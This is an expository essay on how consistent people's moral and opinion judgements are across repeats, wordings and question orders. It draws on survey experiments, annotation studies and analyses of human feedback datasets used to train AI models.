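Moral psychologists have long used sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to let one person die to save others. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six such dilemmas twice, 6–8 days apart. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the agent definitely should sacrifice the one person) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 as neutral.

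The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On average across dilemmas, 14% of people crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other, with a range of 8% to 20%. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Those who crossed moved an average of 3.6 points out of a possible 6, so they weren't just hovering around the middle.

Just over half of the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma, but only about 5% did so on more than two, so a careless minority can't explain the switching. A change in the order of the dilemmas can't explain it either, because each person saw them in the same order both times.

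Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third round to find out whether people had really changed their minds. Those who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching on it again. The researchers argue that a change of mind based on reasons should last, so most of these switches probably weren't based on reasons.

Slips and ambivalence would both make people who have just switched answers more likely than others to switch again. Suppose everyone gives their favoured answer 90% of the time and the opposite answer 10% of the time, whether from slips or ambivalence. Someone who has just switched then has a 50% chance of switching again, compared with 11% for someone who hasn't.

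People's own accounts support the same conclusion. About 16% said they had changed their mind on at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, but these people made less than a fifth of the rating changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong caution that people are often poor judges of why they decided something. Scores on tests of reflective and open-minded thinking hardly predicted who would change their ratings.

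People don't seem to be less consistent about sacrificial dilemmas than about simpler moral questions. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas with two questionnaires of moral statements and found similar stability on three measures. Dilemmas set one moral concern against another, so they should produce less consistent answers if conflict between strong convictions caused most of the instability. The result counts somewhat against ambivalence as the main cause, although people can also be torn over a general statement, such as one about whether loyalty to family matters more than honesty.

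### Offensive posts and Latin grammar

Labelling offensive language is closer to the work that AI companies pay raters to do. In a 2023 study by Gavin Abercrombie, Dirk Hovy and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, raters labelled posts for hate speech twice and repeated 74.5% of their labels on average. In the later four-task experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, the figure for offensive language was 74.4%.

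The later experiment allows a comparison with tasks that involve values less. For sentiment analysis, raters decided whether a text was positive, negative or objective. For entailment, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For anaphora, they decided whether an expression refers to anything, as "it" does in "it is broken" but not in "it is raining".

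| Task | Possible labels | Labels repeated | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 0.54 |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 0.59 |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 0.61 |

Offensive language has the lowest score in the last column, which corrects for chance agreement in the same way as kappa, assuming that raters used all the labels equally often. Its raw percentage is close to the others, but guessing produces more matches with two labels than with three. The differences are small and come from only 50 items per task. Even on the raw percentages, the only reliable difference was between sentiment and anaphora. Moral content may make labels slightly less stable, but this experiment is too small to show it.

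Abercrombie and colleagues found that on only 18% of the offensive-language items, raters repeated their own labels but disagreed with each other, as people with firm but opposing views would. On 30%, raters were inconsistent both with each other and with themselves. By contrast, in the kidney choices, people repeated about 80% of their own answers on cases that divided the group almost evenly. This may be because a post can be unclear in ways that a list of facts about two patients isn't. For example, a rater may not be able to tell whether the writer was joking.

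Judgments without moral content can be much more stable than moral ones, or less stable. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a specialist correcting the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents saw 64 phrases again after weeks or months. With no record of the earlier decisions, the specialist made the same ones at least 99.3% of the time. That figure is an upper bound for the whole collection, because the repeated phrases were stock phrases, which are the easiest to treat consistently.

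Two raters rescored texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* after four months, judging only how subjective each text was. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at 0.58 and 0.42, lower than the 0.66 for dilemmas about killing one person to save five. Raters had disagreed sharply on most of these texts the first time, which probably lowered the correlations.

Across these studies, the stability of a judgement seems to depend more on whether the item allows more than one answer than on whether the judgement is moral. When one patient was clearly the better candidate for the kidney, people chose the same patient about 99% of the time, roughly as often as the Latin specialist repeated an analysis of a stock phrase.

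## What does a change of wording reveal?

When someone chooses differently on a repeated case, the two answers alone don't show why. A framing test gives a further clue by showing whether the answer changes when the same question is worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it for the ratings used to train AI models, as a way to detect preferences that raters construct on the spot. How to interpret the result depends on whether the two wordings mean the same thing.

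### Equivalent wordings and different emphases

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Each statement implies the other, so someone who would accept the operation on the first description and refuse it on the second is strictly inconsistent. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) applies the same reasoning to moral judgements. Someone who thinks an act is wrong must think the same of any case with no morally relevant difference, and describing the same act differently makes no such difference. If her verdict changes with the description, one of her verdicts must be mistaken. In an experiment the paper cites, people were more willing to divert a runaway trolley when researchers described this as saving the five than as killing the one.

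Other rewordings stress a different consideration. American pollsters have asked whether people favour a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun. In another version, they added that such a law might interfere too much with gun owners' rights. Someone who says yes to the first version and no to the second hasn't contradicted herself, because the second includes a reason to oppose the law that she may not have considered. Research on persuasion often uses this kind of framing, and *How the Effects of Emphasizing Ethics are Examined* (2024) reviews 114 experiments on moral framing alone.

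A researcher might ask some raters whether the assisted-dying reply is acceptable and others whether it is unacceptable. Those two wordings are at least meant to be equivalent. Asking whether the reply is acceptable "given that a dying man is entitled to know his options" changes the emphasis, so it can show which reasons sway a rater but not that she is inconsistent.

### "Forbid" and "allow"

In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which half the people were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% would not allow the speeches but only 46% would forbid them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives 75% and 54%, apparently because these figures leave out people with no opinion.

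Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, and a 1983 survey still found a gap of about 19 percentage points. The size of the gap varies with the subject. In a 1989 American survey that Frankovic describes, 32% thought the law should not allow marriages between Black and white people, while 19% thought it should forbid them. In the same survey, the gap was only one point for a speech by an admitted communist, which 35% would not allow and 34% would forbid.

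Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's experiment with about 6,300 people in 36 samples and reported an effect size, d, of 1.96, compared with 0.65 for the original. The d statistic expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. The new result is hard to believe because, on a yes-or-no question, a d that large requires a gap of at least 65 percentage points between two groups of equal size. One possible explanation is that the analysis compared how many people said "no" to each question, although "no" is the intolerant answer to one and the tolerant answer to the other.

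"Forbid" and "allow" may not be exact opposites, so Rugg's result doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz argued that forbidding something seems more extreme than not allowing it. Someone who mildly dislikes speeches against democracy might therefore say no to both questions, because she doesn't want to ban them or to approve of them. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, found in ten experiments that the harshness of the words was only part of the explanation. Answers to "allow" questions also had less clearly defined meanings, which made those questions a less uniform measure of people's attitudes.

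### 200 saved or 400 dead

The two versions of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem (1981) come closer to being equivalent. In both, people imagine that a disease is expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. In one version, programme A will save 200 people, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other, 400 people will die under A, while B offers a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Both programmes save 200 people on average in both versions. But 72% of people chose A when the options described lives saved, and only 22% chose it when they described deaths.

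Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a smaller effect, with a d of 0.60 compared with 1.13 in the original. That is still a gap of nearly 30 percentage points if the choices were fairly evenly split overall, and the effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples.

Psychologists usually treat switching programmes when the wording changes as a departure from rational choice, as *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* (2023) notes. The common objection is that "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400. A reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and perhaps 250. Programme A would then save more people on average than the gamble. If the same reader takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, and perhaps 450, the gamble becomes the better choice. She could therefore switch programmes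 while trying to save as many people as possible both times.

Describing the same thing positively or negatively seems to have a modest average effect on moral judgements. A meta-analysis by McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave different people different versions, the effect size was 0.50, but it fell to 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. On a question that splits people about evenly, 0.22 is a gap of roughly 11 percentage points.

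### Do firm opinions protect people?

Pollsters long assumed that wording sways people with weak opinions but not people with firm ones, and Converse wrote in 1974 that this was probably true.

*Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports 27 experiments in American telephone surveys. In each one, a random half of the respondents heard one version of a question and the rest heard another. The versions differed in wording, order, or the kind of answer offered. Everyone then said how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them, or how certain they were.

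A few experiments used two of these follow-up questions, so there were 31 comparisons. Answers from people with weaker views moved more in 15 of them and less in 16. The table gives some examples, with changes in percentage points. A negative number means that answers moved opposite to the usual direction.

| Change to the question | Follow-up | Stronger views | Weaker views |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" instead of "allow", 1983 | Certainty | 17.0 | 18.9 |
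| "Forbid" instead of "allow", 1984 | Strength of feeling | 21.7 | −0.1 |
| Argument against gun permits added, 1975 | Strength of feeling | −1.0 | 6.9 |
| Argument against gun permits added, 1978 | Strength of feeling | 9.1 | −5.0 |
| Middle option on marijuana penalties added, 1976 | Strength of feeling | 9.5 | 23.2 |

Offering a middle option was the only wording change that consistently had a larger effect on people with weaker views, and it did so in all three experiments that tried it. People who don't feel strongly tend to hold moderate opinions, so a middle answer suits them, but few will give one unless the interviewer offers it. The larger effect may therefore have little to do with being easily swayed.

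Unreliable answers to the fairly crude follow-up questions could have hidden a real difference. But Krosnick and Schuman point out that the difference should then have been small and mostly in the expected direction, and it went the wrong way about half the time. Similar questions had also predicted how stable people's attitudes were and how well those attitudes resisted persuasion. People also answered the follow-up after hearing different versions of the main question, which might have affected how strongly they said they felt. In one experiment, the researchers avoided this by asking the same people both versions a few months apart and using the strength of feeling they had reported the first time. Adding a counterargument to a question about compulsory union membership moved people with strong feelings by 8.5 points and people with weaker feelings by 7.6.

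Later findings are more mixed. In *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects* (1998), Lavine, Huff and colleagues found that the surrounding questions had a larger effect on people with weak attitudes, but only on one of the two issues in their first experiment. In another experiment, the difference appeared only when they measured attitude strength with several questions instead of one. This suggests that Krosnick and Schuman may have missed a difference by using single follow-up questions. However, in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?* (2000), Bassili and Krosnick also combined several measures and still found that strong attitudes gave no general protection against response effects, because different aspects of strength mattered for different effects.

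Indifference may be one reason answers change with the wording. Hippler and Schwarz found the forbid/allow difference mainly among people who didn't care whether the authorities used salt to melt snow on the streets, although the researchers noted that their method might have produced this result. Demaree-Cotton cites a 1998 review in which framing effects shrank or disappeared on subjects people felt strongly about, such as abortion. So a strong conviction may well keep some changes of wording from affecting a rater's answer, but a rater whose answer does change could still hold a strong opinion.

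### Which way should a torn rater move?

If ambivalence makes someone's ratings unstable, changing a question's emphasis should shift them towards whichever consideration the wording brings to mind. A question that mentions a dying man's right to know his options should make her more likely to call the assisted-dying reply acceptable, and one that mentions family pressure should make her less likely to, as the news report did in the earlier example.

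A rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button, by contrast, will do so equally often whichever side's reasons the wording emphasizes. Comparing two versions that emphasize opposing reasons is therefore more informative than switching "allow" to "forbid", which doesn't clearly remind people of either side's reasons.

Krosnick and Schuman's experiments offer only a rough test of this prediction. Their certainty question asked people whether they were very certain or found the issue "a difficult one to reach a decision on", an answer that would suit someone who was torn. When they used it in 1983 with the question about compulsory union membership, the added counterargument moved people who were very certain by 7.0 points and people who found the issue difficult by only 0.3. This is the reverse of the prediction, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Some people may also have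 found the issue difficult because they knew nothing about it. The experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues support the prediction better, because the researchers identified people with mixed feelings directly and found that earlier questions swayed them.

Even a clear shift in the expected direction would not prove that a rater was torn, because people without an opinion can also take a hint from the wording, as some did from the name of the Monetary Control Act. A researcher would also need to know whether the rater had feelings on both sides of the issue before reading that wording.

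### Different raters or the same ones?

The simplest design gives each rater one version at random. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did this with five versions of a task in which 917 people labelled posts for hate speech and offensive language. Because raters see only one version, they can't guess what the researcher is comparing, but the design measures only the average effect of the change.

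Demaree-Cotton used such averages to estimate how often an individual's moral judgement depends on the framing. She reasons that if 90% of people call an act right under one framing and 20% do under another, 70% would have switched answers had they seen the other framing. Across the studies she collected, most of which changed the order of cases rather than the wording, the average share who would have switched was about 20%. This calculation assumes that nobody moves against the trend. If some people do, it underestimates how many change their answers.

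One of her own examples shows how much the averages can hide. In a dilemma about shooting one captive to save the others, 53% of non-philosophers thought that a man called Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19% thought so when the dilemma was about "you". Among philosophers, the figures were 9% for Jim and 36% for "you". In a group with equal numbers of each, the averages would be 31% for Jim and 27.5% for "you", so the wording would seem to make almost no difference, although it would have changed the answers of at least a quarter of the philosophers and at least a quarter of the non-philosophers.

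Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, gave the same people both versions of each item, for four kinds of moral framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. With this design, people may recognise the item and make their answers match. In a 2010 study, participants saw every dilemma with several terms for the moral judgement, and the choice of term explained only about 2% of the variation in answers. *It's not right but it's permitted* objects that seeing all the versions may have given away the purpose of the study. Presenting the versions a couple of weeks apart, among many other items, should reduce this problem.

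### Checking that two wordings mean the same

A researcher can first ask whether a reasonable person could answer the two versions differently without contradicting herself. Demaree-Cotton does this for questions about "Jim" and "you". People know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and these might affect what each of them ought to do. Someone could also think an act is permissible but not right, as in the title *It's not right but it's permitted*, so a researcher shouldn't swap "right" for "permissible" and count every changed answer as an inconsistency. Even with "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a rater may think a reply is neither.

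Writing out whatever a wording leaves unsaid also helps. In the disease problem, the first programme could read "exactly 200 people will be saved and exactly 400 will die". Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated an earlier study that varied how fully such problems described the gamble's outcomes. A researcher could also show both wordings to a separate group and ask what, if anything, would make one true and the other false.

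Changing the task is riskier than changing the wording. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that people's moral judgements could reverse when they were asked to respond in a different way, even when the same people did both tasks. If a developer asks raters to choose between two replies in March and to score each one in April, the change of task could itself reverse their judgements.

### Why an identical repeat is needed

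Suppose raters judge whether a set of replies is acceptable, then judge the same replies two weeks later with a reworded question, and 30% of their ratings change. Some of those ratings would have changed even with the original wording. To estimate how many, the researcher needs a second group, chosen at random, to answer the original question both times, two weeks apart. If 20% of that group's ratings change, the researcher can attribute only the difference of 10 percentage points to the rewording.

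The comparison doesn't identify which ratings changed because of the rewording. Of every 30 that changed, about 20 would probably have changed anyway, and they look the same as the other 10.

If 20% of raters change their answer when a question is repeated and 30% do when it is reworded, the difference does not necessarily mean that the rewording swayed 10% of them. The 20% could arise because 60% of raters have a fixed view and 40% answer at random. The rewording would then have to reverse the views of 10% of all raters, since it can't make random answers any less predictable. But if every rater has a favoured answer and gives it 88.7% of the time, the rewording would have to reverse the favoured answers of about 17%, because some of those people will give the same answer twice by chance, which hides the effect.

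The reworded question may also be harder to answer consistently than the original, perhaps because it is less clear. More ratings could then change even if the new wording doesn't push anyone in a particular direction. To check for this, the researcher can have a third group answer the reworded question both times. If 30% of their ratings change too, the new wording has probably made answers less consistent rather than moved people from one view to another.

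Memory can exaggerate the difference. Raters are more likely to recognise a question they have seen word for word, and to repeat their earlier answer, so the 20% may be too low. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30%, a researcher also needs about 300 pairs of ratings in each group, and more if each rater contributes several pairs.

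## What does a change of order reveal?

Researchers can also keep the wording the same and change only the order in which raters see things. They can vary which of two questions about an item comes first, the order of items in a batch, or which of two replies appears on the left when raters compare them.

| What changes place | What it may do to raters | Pattern it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about one item | The earlier question brings a consideration to mind | People answer a question differently when it comes second |
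| Items in a batch | The last item makes the next look better or worse by contrast | Ratings drop after a good item and rise after a bad one |
| Items in a batch | The last rating carries over to the next | Ratings rise after a high rating and drop after a low one |
| Items in a batch | Raters get tired or bored | Ratings drift or become more erratic as the batch goes on |
| Options in a comparison | Raters favour a position | One side wins more than half the time, whichever reply is there |

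*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering a question into four steps. People work out what the question is about, call up beliefs and feelings, turn these into a judgement, and pick a response. An earlier question can affect any of these steps. It might suggest what a vague question means, remind people of a reason, give them something to compare with, or make them want to look consistent.

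### Hateful first or offensive first?

Kern and colleagues summarise a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, in which raters judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share they labelled offensive barely changed, from 33.8% when that question came first to 35.4% when it came second. Perhaps a rater who has just called a tweet offensive feels she has already objected to it and saves "hate speech" for something worse.

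The gap was much smaller in Kern and colleagues' own experiment with 3,000 tweets. Raters who answered both questions about each tweet before moving on labelled 29.6% as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 28.2% when it came second. In two other versions, raters went through all their tweets with one question and then again with the other. They labelled fewer tweets hateful on the second pass than on the first (31.8% against 33.5%), and also fewer offensive (54.4% against 59.0%). Kern and colleagues suspect that raters were tired by then, but seeing the whole batch once may also have changed their standards.

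The researchers then trained separate models on the labels from each version, using BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to classify text. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's success rates on tweets that raters called hateful and on tweets that they didn't. Balanced accuracy was 70.4% when the training labels came from raters who judged hate speech first, and 68.1% when they came from raters who judged it second. There was no similar drop for offensive language. Models also did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others, so it is hard to say that the models learned a different idea of hate speech from each order.

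The most common labels for each tweet often differed between versions, but different raters labeled each version, and no second group labeled the same version for comparison.

### What one item does to the next

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for the influence of the last item with a simple model:

rating = a + b × previous rating + c × expert rating

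The expert rating stands in for the rating the item should get. If raters respond only to the current item, b should be zero. A positive b suggests that the previous rating carries over to the current one, while a negative b suggests contrast, or the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who has just said yes several times feels that a no is due.

Both patterns turned up. In a task about which of two events happened first, b was negative: raters' odds of choosing a label were about 40% lower if they had just chosen it than if they had just chosen the other one. This appeared only after the researchers excluded people who had given every item the same label. Someone who always clicks "yes" makes neighbouring answers look alike, which can hide a contrast effect in everyone else.

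When people scored the quality of translations on a sliding scale, b was positive. Translations that followed a high-scoring one got scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging 15 raters only reduced the difference to 0.12, because they all saw the translations in the same order. Carry-over was about six times as strong among people whose work the researchers had rejected as poor. Among good raters it faded over the batch, probably because they got used to the scale, whereas tiredness should have made it worse.

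These tasks have little to do with moral or political values. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It reanalyzes hate speech labels that Kern and colleagues had collected, covering 908 raters, 44,550 sets of labels and batches of 50 tweets. In a linear fit to the data, raters were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

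Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom may explain the decline, but it isn't obvious why a bored rater would say no rather than yes. Another possibility is that after forty offensive tweets, the next one just seems mild. The decline is also less certain than it might seem from the number of labels, because everyone who labelled a batch saw the tweets in the same shuffled order. Only about 60 different tweets appeared in fiftieth place, and these may have been slightly milder by chance.

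### Two questions about abortion

In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether a married woman who doesn't want any more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, report that 60.7% said yes when this question came first. When it followed a question about abortion in cases where the baby has a strong chance of a serious defect, 48.1% said yes. The order hardly affected answers to the question about a defect, with 84.0% saying yes when it came first and 83.0% when it came second.

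Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 samples in 12 countries. When the question about the married woman's right to an abortion came second, support for that right fell in every sample except Japan's. The drop ranged from 3.4 points in Sweden to about 21 in Germany, though in one of the two American samples it could have been due to chance.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that people who have just answered the question about a defect assume the next question is about other reasons, so they leave the defect out when they answer it. The other is that not wanting another child may seem a weaker reason by contrast with a serious defect. Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, found that the order also changed the answers of people who opposed abortion for a defect, although they had not accepted that reason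 and so had nothing to leave out. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, people supported abortion about equally for both reasons when each question came first, so there was little to contrast, but the effect still appeared.

Smith suggests that the second question may mean something different when it follows the first. On its own, it covers every reason a woman might have for not wanting a child, including some that people find compelling. It seems to be about a woman with no special circumstances when it comes after a question about one such circumstance. If he is right, someone with a settled view of abortion could say yes in one order and no in the other, because they would be answering different questions.

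Question order can also affect whether people consider a second conviction. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters, compared with 73% of those who had first said whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that people who have just claimed a right for their own side feel it would be unfair to deny it to the other. Someone who distrusts Communists and believes in equal treatment holds two opinions relevant to the question, and the order affects whether she thinks of the second.

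### Whose answers move?

Order can sway people for different reasons, so it helps to know whom it sways. In *Carryover effects in attitude surveys*, one of the experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues on people with mixed feelings, 1,174 people answered questions on six issues. Before each issue, they answered two other questions, either related or unrelated to it. The related questions had a larger effect on people who said their beliefs about the issue were both mixed and important to them. This is evidence against the idea that only people without opinions respond to order, since few people would call an issue important if they had no view on it.

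But order also sways people without opinions. When Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about the Monetary Control Act, 27.5% of people favoured it straight after a block of questions about inflation, but only 12.5% did after unrelated questions. With another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made clear what the issue was. This suggests testing whether an order effect persists after the issue is explained. An explanation should remove an effect that comes from guessing what a question means, but it should do much less for someone who already understands the issue and is torn.

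Smith also found that order had its largest effect on people in the middle of two scales, one about government spending and the other about alienation. He suspected that many of them had no firm attitude and had landed in the middle by answering at random. But they were no less educated than other people, and only those in the middle of the spending scale were less likely to vote. He called his explanation "plausible, but unproven".

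As with wording, opposite shifts can partly cancel out in the average. Answering questions about spending first made most people less likely to object to their taxes, but Smith found that it made the strongest opponents of spending more likely to object.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, even though philosophers who study such dilemmas are especially likely to have opinions about them.

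Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to weaken the order effect in a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The Switch scenario was the trolley dilemma with a boxcar instead of a trolley, in which someone can save five people by diverting it. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path, and Drop replaced the push with a trapdoor. Each participant saw Switch and either Push or Drop, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

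People rated Switch 3.2 on average (mildly good) when it came first and 4.2 (just on the bad side of neutral) when it came second. Push moved much less, from 5.5 when first to 5.2 when second. When Switch came first, 24% of people gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. Contrast can't explain the change in Switch's rating, because it would have made Switch look better after Push.

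The effect was no smaller among philosophers, or among the 40% of them who said they already had a stable opinion on the matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of each case. This group took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that order affects philosophers.

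*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes a rule that fits this pattern: order changes people's judgement of an action only if they normally accept it and have just judged another action unacceptable. A philosopher might be convinced that pushing the hiker is wrong, and also that similar cases deserve similar verdicts. After condemning Push, she may feel bound to judge Switch more harshly, but after approving of Switch, she may still be unable to approve of Push. Her answers would then depend on the order because of her firm convictions.

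This is only one possible explanation, and people may be wrong about how stable their opinions are. Each participant also saw the scenarios in only one order, so we can't tell which of them would have answered differently in the other order. The effect may not extend to general principles. In the first study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push agreed that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The second study found no such difference (59% and 62%).

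### What shuffling removes and what it leaves

Randomising the order lets researchers estimate its average effect, because people who see different orders otherwise differ only by chance. It also stops the order from consistently favouring one item. But the order still affects each rating, which adds variance.

Suppose that raters score the assisted-dying reply from 0 to 100, and that the item before it shifts each score up or down by 6 points. If fifteen raters see the items in the same order and their scores all shift the same way, their average will be off by 6 points. If each rater gets a separate random order, the shifts mostly cancel out and the average will typically be off by about 1.5 points. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a separate order for each rater. This makes the average more accurate, but each rater's own score is still off by 6 points.

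Keeping or reshuffling the item order also affects how consistent raters appear. In the earlier invented data, one rater's two ratings correlated at 0.75, with a residual variance of 150 out of a total of 600. If a 6-point push from item order accounts for 36 (6²) of that 150, reshuffling the items before the second rating leaves the correlation at 0.75. Keeping the same order repeats the push and raises the correlation to (450 + 36)/600 = 0.81, although the raters are no steadier. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept each person's dilemmas in the same order both times, so a new order might have made those people look less consistent.

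Shuffling the two sides of a comparison has a similar limit. Imagine that 80% of raters read both replies and choose A over B 70% of the time, while the other 20% always pick the reply on the left. If A is always on the left, it wins 76% of comparisons. If the sides are random, it wins 66%. In a reward model, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores would be 1.15 in the first case and 0.66 in the second. It would be 0.85 if the model used only the raters who read both replies. Shuffling removes the advantage A gets from its position, but the model then underestimates how strongly those raters prefer A.

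Raters may pick the left reply because they are satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) developed and tested a theory of why the order of options affects survey answers. Kern and colleagues could not measure the effect of order in the version of their task that put every label on one screen, because the hate speech button always came first. They later wrote that they should have included a version with the buttons reversed.

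If the replies are randomly placed on the left or right and the researcher looks only at which reply won, a rater who always picks the left one looks exactly like a rater who picks at random.

| Rater | Picks A overall | Picks the same reply on two shuffled showings | Picks A when it is on the left | Picks A when it is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the left | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
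| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always prefers A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Showing each pair in both orders tells the first two apart, given enough pairs. With a single pair, the coin-tosser has a one-in-four chance of picking the left both times. With ten pairs, her chance of picking the left all twenty times is about one in a million.

A researcher who has recorded the positions doesn't need to repeat any pairs to catch a rater who always picks the left. It is harder to spot a rater who reads carefully and picks the left only when she can't decide, as some people in the kidney studies may have done. If this happens on 10 of 50 pairs, she will pick the left about 30 times, and a rater with no such habit has about a one in ten chance of picking it at least that often. If she sees every pair again with the sides swapped, she will pick the same reply both times on 40 pairs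 and the left side both times on the other 10. The researcher can then ask her whether she was torn on those 10.

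## How much of the feedback used to train AI models reflects a stable preference?

Few datasets of human feedback include planned repeat ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in public data. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining people's preferences without first checking that the ratings express preferences at all. Some raters in their data gave wildly different scores to the same or similar text, but the evidence is much weaker on how often this happens and why.

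### Four categories and their tests

The researchers sort ratings into four categories and link each to a pattern that a researcher could look for.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task demands it | Ratings of the same item change over time |
| Constructed preference | The rater builds a judgement from whatever stands out at the time | Ratings change with the wording |
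| Measurement artifact | The rater misuses the task or scale, or groups of raters read a criterion differently | Illogical ratings of clear-cut items, or items that work differently in different groups |
| Genuine preference | The rater's own values or tastes | Ratings hold steady over time and across wordings, fit related attitudes and predict behaviour |

A change in someone's rating, whether or not the wording changed, doesn't show whether they had no opinion or constructed a judgement when asked. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a constructed judgement can change even when the wording stays the same. People with no opinion can also answer differently when the wording changes, because they can take cues from it.

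A rater who is torn over assisted dying could fail both tests even though her convictions are real. The researchers allow for genuine preferences that are "uncrystallized", which they associate with ambivalence, but they offer no separate test for such preferences.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM

The first dataset, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 AI models. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to make some of these conversations about their values or a controversial topic. Each person saw replies to their opening message from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies at every turn for the person to rate. Kirk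 and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds noise within each person's ratings because it takes more thought than picking the best reply.

Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs in which one person rated very similar material twice. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by 15 points or more. They chose this threshold because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within raters' scores. This is a low threshold, because if such differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% will exceed one standard deviation however steady the raters are.

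Many of the 136 pairs weren't repeats. An appendix shows that 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In most of the others, the rater had given different scores to different replies, as raters should if one reply is better.

Another appendix gives very different totals for the same similarity threshold. It counts 43,933 pairs, of which 55% differed by at least 15 points. PRISM's published totals imply that it contains roughly 42,000 pairs of replies by different models to the same opening message. The larger count may therefore consist mostly of such pairs, in which case the 55% is almost no evidence about consistency.

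For a stricter sample, the researchers kept only pairs that shared the same prompt, reply and model. This left 44 cases, with differences of 15 to 90 points. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as an uncrystallized genuine preference.

One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. Another person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They counted as an artifact one rater's scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the user's question.

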